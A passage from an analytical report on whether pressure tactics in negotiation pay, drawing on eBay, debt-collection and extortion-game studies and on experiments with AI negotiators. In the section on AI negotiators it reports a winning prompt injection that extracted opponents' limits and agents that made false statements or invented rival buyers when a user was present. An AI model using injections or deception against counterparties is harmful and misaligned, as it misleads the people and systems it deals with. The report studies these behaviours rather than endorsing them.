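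Keniston and colleagues show that this pattern can arise among bargainers who care only about money and don't know each other's limits. In their model, neither side can do better by departing from the pattern, given what each believes about the other. So the pattern need not come from a sense of fairness, and the fact that it is common doesn't prove that people would punish someone who ignored it.

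#### Concessions, refusals and messages

eBay bargainers also show what NBER calls "reciprocal gradualism", in which each side answers a larger concession with a larger one of its own. This fits Osgood's advice better than Siegel and Fouraker's aspiration theory, which predicts that a generous concession encourages the other side to hold out. It also agrees with the laboratory finding that softline negotiators do best when they match the other side's concessions.

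The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers didn't control how much each side conceded. When a seller asks far too much and a buyer offers far too little, both must move a long way to reach a deal, so their large concessions will be correlated even if neither is responding to the other's.

Send and Serena used the same eBay data to study sellers who answer an offer by repeating their asking price, a plain hardline strategy. As in the invented town, it is hard to tell whether the strategy helps them, because a seller with a rare item and a dozen interested buyers can repeat her price without much risk and would have sold the item well anyway.

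eBay Germany gave researchers a cleaner comparison on May 23, 2016, when it began letting desktop users attach a message to an offer while mobile users still could not. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared how the two groups' results changed, the same difference-in-differences method used for the Firestone tyres. Among people who wrote messages because the site now allowed it, bargaining broke down 14% less often. If 55 of every 100 negotiations had failed before, about 47 would fail afterwards.

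People started writing messages at once, but the benefit came later, apparently because regular users learned what to say. Messages that resembled those of experienced sellers were more likely to lead to acceptance. This supports the laboratory result that people refuse fewer profitable offers after a chat. The evidence doesn't show which words helped, so experienced sellers' messages might be either friendlier or firmer than beginners' messages.

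### Angry messages in eBay disputes

People in a dispute usually start out aggrieved, whereas haggling over a price can begin cheerfully. Friedman, Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution*, studied complaints that eBay users took to SquareTrade, an online mediation firm. The firm passed the complaint from one side (the filer) to the other (the respondent), and either could then try to settle. If they failed, the filer could pay $15 for a mediator.

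The researchers began with 681 mediated cases. They dropped 217 in which the parties only wanted to correct a rating, 93 in which the respondent never answered and 16 with an unclear result. In 42% of the 355 that remained, both sides accepted the mediator's proposal.

A computer program measured anger by counting words such as "hate" and "pissed" in each side's first comments. Angrier complaints were less likely to end in a settlement, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.11). Angry complaints were much more strongly correlated with angry replies (0.49), and Friedman and colleagues conclude that angry complaints reduce settlements by provoking angry replies. Their figures are consistent with this but don't establish it. Angry replies had a correlation of only −0.10 with settlement, so the effect through replies would be about −0.05 (0.49 × −0.10), less than half of the −0.11.

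#### When the respondent had a bad name

Anger did less harm against respondents who already had poor eBay ratings. Friedman and colleagues expected this because such people have more to lose from another complaint. They measured reputation as the ratio of negative and neutral ratings to positive ones, which averaged 0.04.

To illustrate the effect, they calculated it for respondents whose ratios were one standard deviation (0.10) above and below the average. The lower ratio is below zero, which is impossible, so their figure for people with good reputations exaggerates the harm. The table applies their regression to possible ratios, starting from a 42% chance of settlement and adding one angry word per hundred to the complaint.

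| Respondent's bad ratings for every 100 good ones | Chance of settlement after the extra anger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 8 | 42% |
| 14 | 60% |

The rise in the last row and the fall in the second could both be due to chance. The difference between respondents with good and bad reputations is more reliable. One extra angry word per hundred is a large increase, since the average complaint had about 0.28 per hundred.

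This fits the laboratory finding that anger works on people with little power and not on those with a lot. But the laboratory studies found large gains against weak recipients, while the disputes show only that anger did no clear harm. Another possible explanation, which Friedman and colleagues mention, is that respondents with bad ratings settled because they knew they were partly to blame.

#### What the disputes leave out

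Filers were somewhat angrier when the respondent had a bad reputation, and such respondents settled less often in any case. Anger was still linked to failure to settle after controlling for reputation, but the researchers could not control for how badly the respondent had behaved. For example, a man who paid $500 for a bicycle that never arrived will write a furious complaint, and the person who kept his money is unlikely to settle.

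Leaving out the 93 respondents who never answered may hide some of the damage, because an angry complaint may have discouraged some of them from replying. Counting them as failures lowers the settlement rate from 42% to 33%.

The data don't include the terms of the settlements either. An angry filer might settle less often but get a bigger refund, so testing whether anger pays requires both the settlement rate and the refund size. A cold letter threatening legal action would score zero for anger, so the study provides little evidence about threats.

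Disputes about larger sums were slightly less likely to settle (−0.11). This suggests that people don't always become more accommodating when the stakes rise, although large claims may also be harder to compromise on.

Disputes in which a rating was an issue settled more often (0.22), the strongest link with settlement in the study. A bad rating resembles the punishments that Schelling thought compellence needs, because it keeps hurting the other side until they give in. Only a SquareTrade mediator could have the rating removed, and only with both sides' agreement, so a person who had left one still had something to trade. One seller wrote, "I will give her a full refund if she takes the bad feedback off." Unlike a day lost to a strike, a bad rating can be undone, which gives both sides a reason to settle after it has been left.

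### Threats in a market where sellers cheat

The economists Haimanti Bhattacharya and Subhasish Dugar have run experiments in real marketplaces, where the researchers rather than the buyers decide who uses the tactic. Their earlier experiment (Dugar and Bhattacharya 2020) took place in a market where sellers cheat on weight. Sellers cheated more when buyers bargained over the price, and more when the bargaining succeeded than when it failed. Buyers who bargained ended up worse off overall.

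Bhattacharya and Dugar (2024), in *Can threats improve payoffs from bargaining in markets with retaliations?*, varied how strongly buyers threatened sellers while asking for a discount. Sellers could retaliate with hidden fraud, and did so more as the threats grew stronger. Buyers lost more from the added fraud than they gained in discounts. They did best when they made no threat and worst when they made the strongest one.

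In an invented example, rice costs $10 a kilo. A buyer threatens the seller and gets $1 off, but he gives her only 880 grams. She has paid $9 for $8.80 worth of rice, so she is 20 cents worse off than if she had paid full price for a full kilo. With a stronger threat, she gets $1.50 off but only 800 grams. She then pays $8.50 for $8 worth of rice, losing 50 cents while believing that she got a bargain.

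This is the closest field test of when threats pay, because it counts both the discount and the retaliation. It supports the experiments in which people conceded openly to an angry opponent and sabotaged him in secret.

Resentment is probably not the only reason sellers cheat buyers who bargain. If sellers cheat more after bargaining that succeeds, they may be recovering the discount, and they might also cheat a polite buyer who wins one. Bringing her own scales would then help her more than softening her tone.

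The result should hold wherever the seller can cut quality without the buyer noticing. Bhattacharya and Dugar think it matters most for *credence goods*, such as a mechanic's overhaul, which buyers can't judge well even after buying them. But the experiment's market allowed hidden fraud, so the result doesn't show that a threat would backfire over a bicycle the buyer has ridden and inspected.

### Threats over unpaid money

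Debtors have fewer ways to retaliate. *When threats and encouragements are effective in bargaining* (2006) analysed 5,561 verbal exchanges in 192 telephone calls between debt collectors and debtors to find out whether the effect of a threat depends on the mood the debtor shows.

Debt collectors were most successful at getting debtors to discuss terms when they threatened unresponsive debtors who showed no distress or other negative feeling, and encouraged those who did. Calm, unresponsive debtors may not yet have taken the debt seriously, so a threat gives them new information. Distressed debtors probably already know they are in trouble, and a threat may only make them defensive or lead them to hang up.

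A scripted counterpart can't adjust to the other person in this way. If the debt-collection result is right, the average effect of a threat combines its effects on people it persuades and people it drives away. A bicycle seller could tell a buyer who has gone quiet that another buyer is coming at six, and reassure one who sounds upset.

However, collectors chose when to threaten, and a skilled collector may have threatened the debtors who were ready to talk anyway. The study also measured whether debtors were willing to discuss terms, not whether they paid, and a debtor might agree just to get off the phone.

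*Not a Big Surprise That Threatening People Collects More Money*, a post on a debt-advice website, reports that in a randomised experiment on Detroit residents who had not filed their income tax returns, a message drawing attention to the penalties collected the most money. The researchers quoted in the post concluded that even an implied threat can make people comply.

The tax office is better placed to make threats than almost any negotiator, because it plainly has both the power and the right to impose the penalty. The resident can't switch to another tax office and has no obvious way to retaliate, whereas the rice seller could punish the buyer within seconds by giving short weight. This difference may well explain why threats brought in money in Detroit but lost money in the market, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

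American lenders often pass overdue debts to outside agencies. Fedaseyeu and Hunt (2015) argue in *The Economics of Debt Collection* that an important reason is the lenders' concern for their reputations. In their model, the agencies can end up using harsher methods than the lenders would use themselves, which they say appears to match the evidence. A lender that outsources for this reason must think that threats collect money and that future customers would hold the threats against it. But hiring an agency may not fully protect the lender's reputation, because borrowers may still blame it for handing over their debts.

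### Lawyers and governments

The survey of lawyers in Chicago and Milwaukee, who mostly rated unethical adversarial opponents as ineffective, has the selection problem too. Lawyers may turn aggressive when their case is weak, and clients with weak cases may look for an aggressive lawyer. Opponents would then see such lawyers lose often, whether or not the aggression hurt their results. The raters also saw only the cases in which they faced each lawyer, not the claims that people dropped because they feared that lawyer.

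Governments' public threats are easier to collect, but a success rate based on them would be distorted for similar reasons. A weak state that expects a threat may give way in private before anyone makes it. A state that defies a public threat is therefore more likely to be able to bear the punishment or to doubt that it will come. Leaders also choose whom to threaten, and easy targets may raise the success rate again.

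What counts as a success is also often unclear. To score Trump's 2019 threat to close the Mexican border, which he dropped, a researcher would have to decide whether Mexico did anything it wouldn't have done otherwise. Even then, a government's threat may be a poor guide to how threats work in a bicycle sale. A head of state who gives in can lose face before a whole country, and Brown's experiment on audiences suggests that this would make retaliation more likely.

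Governments negotiating over tariffs split the difference, as used-car buyers do. This finding concerns the offers they made each other, not whether threatening a tariff gains them anything.

### Laboratory findings and field findings compared

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from real markets and disputes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High openings raise the agreed price | Splitting the difference would produce this, but nobody assigned the openings | Agrees, weakly |
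| Hardline negotiators earn more money on average | eBay's records don't separate tough bargainers from those with better items or more buyers | Untested |
| Most talks end in a deal | More than half of eBay haggling fails, and so did 58% of the mediated disputes | Disagrees |
| Matching the other side's concessions works well | eBay bargainers answer larger concessions with larger ones | Agrees, weakly |
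| Talking reduces the number of failed deals | Breakdowns fell by 14% among eBay Germany users who took up messages | Agrees |
| Anger makes some people walk away | Angrier complaints settled less often | Agrees |
| Anger wins concessions from people with little power | It did no clear harm against respondents with bad ratings, but the terms of settlement are unknown | Agrees in part |
| Threats make people comply | A message about penalties brought in the most money from Detroit residents who had not filed tax returns | Agrees |
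| People who give in to pressure retaliate in secret | Sellers cheated threatening buyers out of more than the discount | Agrees, with a larger loss |
| Late threats work better than early ones | None of these records measured the timing | Untested |
| People ask for less from someone who was angry last time | None of these records followed the same pair into a second deal | Untested |

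## Adjusting the estimates for a machine negotiator

Most of the estimates so far describe how people respond to other people, or to programs they mistook for people. The phone sellers thought the angry buyer was another student, and the sellers who read "Take it or leave it" thought a person had sent it. These estimates therefore apply fairly directly to an AI negotiator that passes for a person. They may not apply if its owner discloses that it is a machine. People might mind a greedy offer less from a machine, or they might doubt that it would carry out its threats.

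There is much less evidence about people who knew they were negotiating with a machine. Researchers have far more data on machines negotiating with each other, because they can run thousands of those negotiations overnight without paying participants. Those experiments show what one program can get from another, but a program may respond to a threat very differently from a person.

### Unfair offers from a computer

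If people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game to punish a greedy proposer, they should refuse a computer's low offers less often, because a computer has no feelings to hurt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, argue that people may be much less likely to demand fairness from a machine than from a person. They cite, among other research, Blount (1995) on how people's preferences depend on what they think caused an unfair outcome.

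Greater tolerance could change which offer earns the most. In the Dufwenberg game, first players who left their partner $3 averaged $10.60, because 38% of partners refused, while those who left $5 averaged about $13.90. If a computer made the same offers and nobody refused $5, that offer would always earn $15. The $3 offer would then earn more only if over 88% of people accepted it, compared with 62% in the original game.

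An AI negotiator works for somebody. If a bicycle seller lets a chatbot haggle for her and it quotes an insulting price, the buyer knows that refusing will hurt her. People who accept a bad split from a computer when nobody receives the computer's share might be less willing to accept one from her chatbot.

In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) call the evidence mixed on how closely bargaining with AI resembles bargaining with people. They cite an ultimatum study by Ozkes and colleagues (2024) among those that point to strong connections between the two, and a study of alternating offers by Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) among those that found important differences. They treat whether a dominant AI provokes the same resistance as a dominant person as an open question.

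### Programs that extort people

A program can also apply pressure without sending any messages. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had people play it for 60 rounds against a program. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a later analysis of the same data, each player got 30 euro cents if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got nothing.

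Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, two players can do better by cooperating and punishing each other's defections. But Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can use the repetition to take more than an equal share. Their *extortionate* rule sets the probability of cooperating in the next round based only on what happened in the last one. The table shows the stronger of the two extortionate rules that Hilbe and colleagues tested, alongside the stronger of their *generous* rules.

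| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortionate program cooperates | Chance that the generous program cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
| Only the person cooperated | 54% | 100% |
| Only the program cooperated | 0% | 18% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

The extortionate program defects in the first round, and the generous one cooperates.

#### One round of extortion

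Suppose a woman is playing against the extortionate program and both cooperated in the last round. The program will now cooperate with a probability of 69%. If she cooperates too, she can expect

0.692 × 30 = 20.8 cents

and if she defects, she can expect

0.692 × 50 + 0.308 × 10 = 37.7 cents

So defecting earns her about 17 cents more in this round. But the program never cooperates straight after she defects. If she cooperates again in the next round, she earns nothing instead of the 19.3 cents she could otherwise have expected. She can also expect 3 cents less in the round after that, because the program is less likely to cooperate after a round in which it defected. She loses more than 22 cents to gain 17, so she would do better to keep cooperating.

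If she always cooperates, the program cooperates in only about 64% of rounds. It then averages 37.3 cents a round and she averages 19.1. Both do better than the 10 cents they would get from mutual defection, but the program's improvement is three times hers. In a long game this ratio holds whatever she does:

program's average − 10 = 3 × (her average − 10)

The program's opponent can reduce its earnings only by reducing her own. The program resembles a hardline seller who answers each of the buyer's concessions with a smaller one, but still gives enough that the buyer would lose money by walking away.

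#### When people did not know

Hilbe and colleagues told their 60 students nothing about who or what they were playing. The two extortionate programs always earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs. The stronger extortionate program averaged 19.2 cents a round and the stronger generous program 23.7. Taken together, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

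The difference arose because people cooperated 34% of the time against extortion and 68% of the time against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing generosity. Cooperating 10 percentage points less often with the stronger extortionate program cost people about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

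Hilbe and colleagues considered whether the students had too little time to learn that cooperating would pay. They doubted it, because the students cooperated more with the generous rules, which were just as complicated and gave similar financial incentives to cooperate. Over half of the participants also said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. The result agrees with the refusals in the ultimatum game, although extortion is harder to recognise than a single unfair offer.

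#### When people knew

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China with 256 students, using the two strong rules and the same payoffs, in points instead of cents (3 points for 30 cents). They told half of the students they were playing a fixed computer program, and told the others only that they had a fixed opponent. Half played at least 60 rounds and half at least 500.

| | At least 60 rounds | At least 500 rounds |
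|---|---|---|
| People did not know it was a program | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin |
| People knew | No reliable difference | Extortion earned more |

In the long game with informed players, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. People cooperated about as often with either (68% and 65%), but by the formula they averaged about 1.65 points against the extortionate program, roughly 40% less than the 2.75 or so they averaged against the generous one.

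Wang and colleagues got the same result as Hilbe and colleagues under the same conditions, so the two studies do not contradict each other. The change came from what people knew and how long they played, not from a difference between German and Chinese students. People who knew they were playing a program were more willing to cooperate after it had defected, which suggests that they took the defection less personally. They also needed time to work out the program's rule, which is hard when the rule involves chance. Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

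Even in this case, extortion did not do much better than ordinary cooperation would have. Two players who always cooperate get 3 points a round, and the extortionate program passed that average only late, reaching 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. Neither study included a program that copied the person's last move, so neither shows that extortion beats plain reciprocity.

Five hundred rounds is also a very long relationship. A supplier who negotiated with a firm's program every week would need almost ten years to complete that many, though one who negotiated every day would need less than a year and a half. The students could not leave, either. Wang and colleagues point out that people cannot escape this kind of extortion unless they can quit the game, as most customers can.

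#### Extortion between people

Games between two people suggest that power, including the option to quit, matters a great deal. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

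In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the 13 players in the stronger position who used extortion averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the 16 who did not. But these players chose their own behavior, so the extortioners may have had more submissive partners. By contrast, in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who got a €10 bonus for being competitive beat their partners but earned less from the game itself than generous players did. They came out ahead only because of the bonus.

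### Anger and threats from a machine

A person who knows that a program feels nothing could still take its angry messages as a clue to its limit. If the bicycle buyer's program sends such messages only when the price approaches $490, they are informative whether or not anybody is angry. People who often deal with a program that sends them at every price will find out that they are uninformative.

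People do seem to infer intentions from emotional displays. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* describes an experiment by de Melo and Terada in which participants played the prisoner's dilemma with counterparts that copied their last move. Participants cooperated more when the counterpart showed joy after both had cooperated than when it showed joy after exploiting them. It is less clear how people react when a display contradicts the behavior, such as a smile from an extortionist. They may pay more attention to it because it is puzzling, or dismiss it as fake. Dismissal would be a problem for an AI negotiator that displays anger, since faked anger won nothing in Tng and Au's experiments when people saw through it.

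A threat from a machine may be more or less believable than one from a person. Schelling advised negotiators to bind themselves by handing a threat to an agent who cannot back down, and a program could be such an agent. If the bicycle buyer's software automatically posts a bad review when the seller refuses, she has every reason to believe the threat. With a $400 offer from a shop and a review that would do $30 of damage, her minimum price falls by the full $30, instead of the $18 in the earlier example. But if she takes the message for standard text and puts the chance of a review at 20%, her minimum falls by only $6. The buyer could not know beforehand which would happen.

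### AI callers and late payments

The best evidence on how people respond when a machine presses them for real money comes from debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied telephone calls to borrowers who had missed a payment. They used a randomised experiment and a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off, who should otherwise be alike. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones in both analyses.

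Replacing the AI with human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the initial late payment than those called only by people. They were also more likely to miss later payments. On a $200 late payment, 1% is $2, so a lender that saved more than this on wages might still prefer the AI, at least before counting the later missed payments.

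Choi and colleagues suggest this may be partly because AI is worse at getting people to make promises that feel binding. If they are right, the problem would affect negotiation too. A buyer who agreed on $458 with the seller's chatbot may feel freer not to turn up than if he had agreed on it with her. She gains $58 on each sale, so five more no-shows per hundred agreed sales would cost her an average of $2.90 per agreed sale.

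The experiments compare AI callers with human callers, not threatening calls with friendly ones. They therefore do not show whether only the AI's threats were less effective than a person's or whether everything it said was. Human collectors did best when they matched threats and encouragement to the debtor's mood. An AI that misjudged the mood would lose that advantage, but this is only one of many possible explanations for why the AI callers did worse.

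### People bargaining with language models

Recent AI negotiators are mostly built on *language models*, systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can write and answer messages. They can make arguments and invent threats that the scripted programs in earlier experiments could not. A few researchers have had people bargain with these newer negotiators.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people played retailers and a language model played their supplier. The model reproduced many patterns seen when two people bargain, but it needed instructions about its minimum profit to behave stably. The experiment is better evidence of how models bargain than of how pressure affects people.

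In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) also let people negotiate with models following about 250 different sets of instructions. By the time of their first report, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations. The researchers estimated that they needed at least 100 negotiations per model to rank the models reliably, but they had roughly six, so these data cannot yet show whether dominant instructions earned more from people than friendly ones.

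After each negotiation, people and the models they negotiated with rated how they felt, which offers a clue about resentment. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.54, so one side's rating explained about 29% of the variance in the other's. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings about models extend to people. But the correlation does not establish that people and models give up the same amount of money or walk out equally often.

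None of these experiments randomly assigned a language model to threaten people or express anger at them. Any estimate of whether either tactic would work has to combine the debt-collection result with older experiments, in which programs played simple games or sent prepared messages.

### Language models bargaining with each other

The experiments in the rest of this section test tactics on AI negotiators, not people. They help predict how one company's AI negotiator will fare against another's, but they cannot replace evidence about how people respond to pressure.

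#### The MIT competition

Vaccaro and colleagues invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a language model, then had every model negotiate against every other. The models played a buyer and seller of a chair, a landlord and tenant, and a recruiter and job candidate. The first report covers about 120,000 negotiations, and Liang and Xu give 182,812 for the published version. According to MIT Sloan, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers.

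The researchers had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and self-interest. Warm negotiators reached more deals but got less from the deals they reached. When the two sides could trade across several issues, the extra deals more than made up for this. Dominant negotiators got more from the deals they reached but created less value together with the other side. Dominance had no reliable effect on how many deals they reached.

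A developer who looked only at completed deals would therefore choose dominance and miss the advantage of warmth. But the researchers did not assign warmth at random, and people who asked for it may also have written better instructions in other ways. Every negotiator in the competition also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old.

The instructions that won their negotiator the largest share used a *prompt injection*, a message written so that the other model treats it as a command, which would not work on a person. It made opponents reveal the worst terms they would accept, and the negotiator then answered unfavourable terms with "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition. A developer who tested only against other models could mistake a weakness in those models for a good bargaining tactic.

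#### Angry models

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had models act as buyers and sellers and haggle over 350 consumer products, from groceries to houses. They instructed the models to show one of five emotions or gave them no emotional instructions. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was lower than the seller's cost, so no deal was possible unless one of them broke its instructions.

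Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations, compared with about 15% for neutral buyers and 29% for happy ones. This was even though sellers lowered their prices faster for angry buyers than for happy ones, which looks like the concessions that people make. 87% of angry buyers' talks ended in rejection, and they lasted about six rounds on average, compared with more than ten for neutral buyers.

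In Yip and Schweinsberg's experiments, people walked away from an angry program, but here the buyer playing the angry part usually ended the talks itself. This is closer to Pillutla and Murnighan's finding that angry people reject offers they would do better to accept. A firm that instructs its negotiator to sound angry might therefore lose sales before it learns how customers react, although newer models may be better at sounding angry without ending the talks.

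#### Pressure in words and pressure in offers

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that negotiated on behalf of a user against an institution that applied different kinds of pressure. In tests where the institution changed its wording but kept the same schedule of concessions, language that stressed urgency or claimed authority made almost no difference to how often the models broke their instructions. But the rate at which the models succeeded without failing their user fell by 7 percentage points when the institution opened with a very low offer, and by 9 when it refused to concede. The models responded to stonewalling by escalating the matter 56% of the time.

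Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found something similar in 11,200 negotiations with newer models. They compared models that had only written instructions with models that could consult a simulated user. The models with a user bargained harder and got a 13.7% better payoff on average. They also misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often, for example by making false statements or inventing urgency. One threatened to turn to other buyers when the game had none.

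This misbehavior did not correlate with payoffs, but more ambitious opening offers correlated strongly with them. So against another model, a high demand seems to win more than an empty threat. People might respond to the threat, though, since the sellers in Sinaceur and colleagues' experiment conceded almost as much as they could to a threatening program.

#### Strength and skill

People usually yield more when they have little power, and less when they have a good alternative. In *LLM Rationalis*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found little sign of this in four small language models. The models bargained over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. People given the same task settled in the middle, at about $230,000, while two of the models settled at $225,000. When the researchers gave one side a better alternative or more time, the models mostly opened at the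 same extremes as before. A threat to leave might therefore affect such a model less than it would a person, who would think about what they would lose if the deal fell through.

Shah and colleagues also concluded that more capable models did not negotiate better. The four they tested were all small, and later comparisons suggest the opposite. Liang and Xu describe Project Deal (2026), in which employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade their real belongings, with no person involved in the bargaining. The more capable models sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. They may have pressed harder or judged better what things were worth.

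In Liang and Xu's 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a supplier, a more capable model took the larger share when it faced a weaker one from the same company. When the models came from different companies, the split depended more on which company made each model than on capability. The most capable version of Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. The weakest models in the study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of their negotiations, and the strongest never did. High demands may therefore win much more from a weak model than from a strong one.

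#### Refusals

Language models also refuse less often than people do. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then had groups of models play the same games. Each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, while each player had a private value for every other color. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, the first can trade a blue chip for one of the second's green chips. The first then gains 30 cents and the second gains 40.

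People and OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up with similar total gains (59% and 62% of the possible maximum in the game with three colors). The models made generous proposals that other models usually accepted, while people made tougher proposals that other people refused more often. Qian and colleagues also wrote a program that calculated the most profitable proposal each time. Groups of these programs gained the most, up to 80% of the maximum, even though their proposals were so self-interested that others in the group often refused them.

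This result is weaker evidence for hard bargaining than it looks, because a refused proposal only uses up one of nine turns and the players carry on trading. The programs also assumed that the others would accept any trade that made them better off, which was true because the others were copies of the same program. People in the ultimatum game turn down such offers. Qian and colleagues never mixed people and machines in a group, so no person had to respond to a machine's proposal, or vice versa.

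The models in Liang and Xu's study reached agreement in 98.9% of their negotiations, while more than half of the haggling on eBay ends without a deal. If a developer tests the bicycle seller's high opening on models that agree this readily, and it deters them as much as the pooled estimate for people suggests, the share of deals would fall only to 97.7% and the seller's average gain would rise from $49.45 to $56.65. In the same calculation for human buyers, who settle only 71% of the time, her average gain fell from $35.50 to $30.93.

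## Adding up the payoff for an agent trained to maximise it

Before any later losses, a high opening price earns the bicycle seller about $1.85 more per negotiation than ordinary bargaining. Suppose the buyer runs a courier firm and would otherwise come back for five more bicycles, each worth $45 to the seller on average. If the high opening price lowers the chance of those sales by one percentage point, the seller loses $2.25 on average, which is more than the tactic gained. So whether the tactic pays depends on the buyer and what happens after the sale, and an agent will learn this only if its reward includes the later losses.

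### Four cases

The table applies the payoff test to four situations. In each, a completed sale is worth $50 with ordinary bargaining and $58 with the tactic, and the tactic divides the odds of a deal by 2.14. That last figure comes from the pooled estimate for ambitious openings, and the other inputs are invented.

| Situation | Assumptions | Ordinary bargaining | With the tactic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
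| One deal, buyer has no good alternative | 95% of negotiations normally end in a deal | $47.50 | $52.12 | +$4.62 |
| One deal, buyer has a good alternative | 75% normally end in a deal | $37.50 | $33.84 | −$3.66 |
| Repeated dealings with one buyer | 90% normally end in a deal; the tactic lowers the chance of five later sales, worth $45 each, by 3 percentage points | $270.00 | $265.10 | −$4.90 |
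| Many buyers who share information | 90% normally end in a deal; a quarter of 20 later buyers hear of the tactic, and she earns $2 less from each of those | $945.00 | $936.85 | −$8.15 |

The gain from a buyer with no good alternative is fairly robust. If the tactic raises the price by only $5, the lowest of the corrected estimates, the seller is still $1.93 ahead. If it instead drives away buyers at the worst rate in the interval, she is 92 cents ahead. If both happen, she loses $1.58.

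Retaliation is the bigger danger where the other side still has work to do. If a mechanic who depends on a customer's business takes back more than $5.14 of value on each completed job, the customer's gain disappears. On an overhaul worth $100, that is about 5% of the work, a much smaller drop than Hart and Schweitzer measured.

When the buyer has a good alternative, walk-outs cut the seller's closing rate from 75% to 58%, so she would need about $14 more on each sale to break even. Only the uncorrected estimate of the gain, $18, is that large, and people with good alternatives tend to concede less to pressure than others do. If other buyers are waiting, though, the tactic pays as long as the delay from each failed negotiation costs her less than about $21.

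When a seller deals with the same buyer repeatedly, the chance of losing him matters most. The tactic stops being profitable once it lowers the chance of future sales by 0.8 percentage points. If he decides that she is tough and pays $2 more on each later sale, the tactic stays profitable up to a drop of about 4.6 points.

When buyers share information, whether the tactic pays depends on how many of them hear about it. If just one of the 20 has heard and the seller earns $2 less from him, she has lost more than the $1.85 she gained.

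An AI negotiator is more likely than a private seller to be in one of the last two situations. Liang and Xu note that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers who were previously too small to be worth a negotiator's time, so both gains and systematic errors multiply across transactions. Suppliers who all deal with the same agent also have more to compare than people who each bought one bicycle from the same woman.

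#### Legal costs

Asking a high price is legal almost everywhere, but a threat may not be, and demanding money under threat of damaging someone's reputation can amount to extortion or blackmail. If one threat in 1,000 leads to a claim that costs the seller $5,000, the average cost is $5 per threat, more than she gains even from the buyer with no good alternative.

Pressure tactics that rely on lies carry a separate legal risk. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, note that Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act covers deceptive commercial communication, and that an EU directive covers similar deception of consumers. A seller's agent that invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer could therefore make the seller liable, even if it never threatens anyone. The seller would pay, but the agent's reward would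 not fall unless its developers subtracted the cost from it.

### What the reward leaves out

Developers can train a model to negotiate by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts the task many times and a program adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score, called the *reward*. The next table shows how much more reward the tactic would earn than ordinary bargaining under three ways of scoring the same four cases.

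| Situation | Completed deals only | All negotiations, each scored alone | Everything counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No good alternative | +$8.00 | +$4.62 | +$4.62 |
| Good alternative | +$8.00 | −$3.66 | −$3.66 |
| Repeated dealings | +$8.00 | +$1.85 | −$4.90 |
| Shared information | +$8.00 | +$1.85 | −$8.15 |

A developer who averages over completed deals would see the same $8 improvement everywhere. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which language models run a simulated business and buy from suppliers, guards against this error and notes that an agent scored only on the deals it closes could take one excellent deal and abandon the rest. The agents that gained most per deal were also the ones that sometimes held out until the talks collapsed.

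Two recent training experiments avoid that mistake. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to buy 802 real products from another model. Its reward was

(budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

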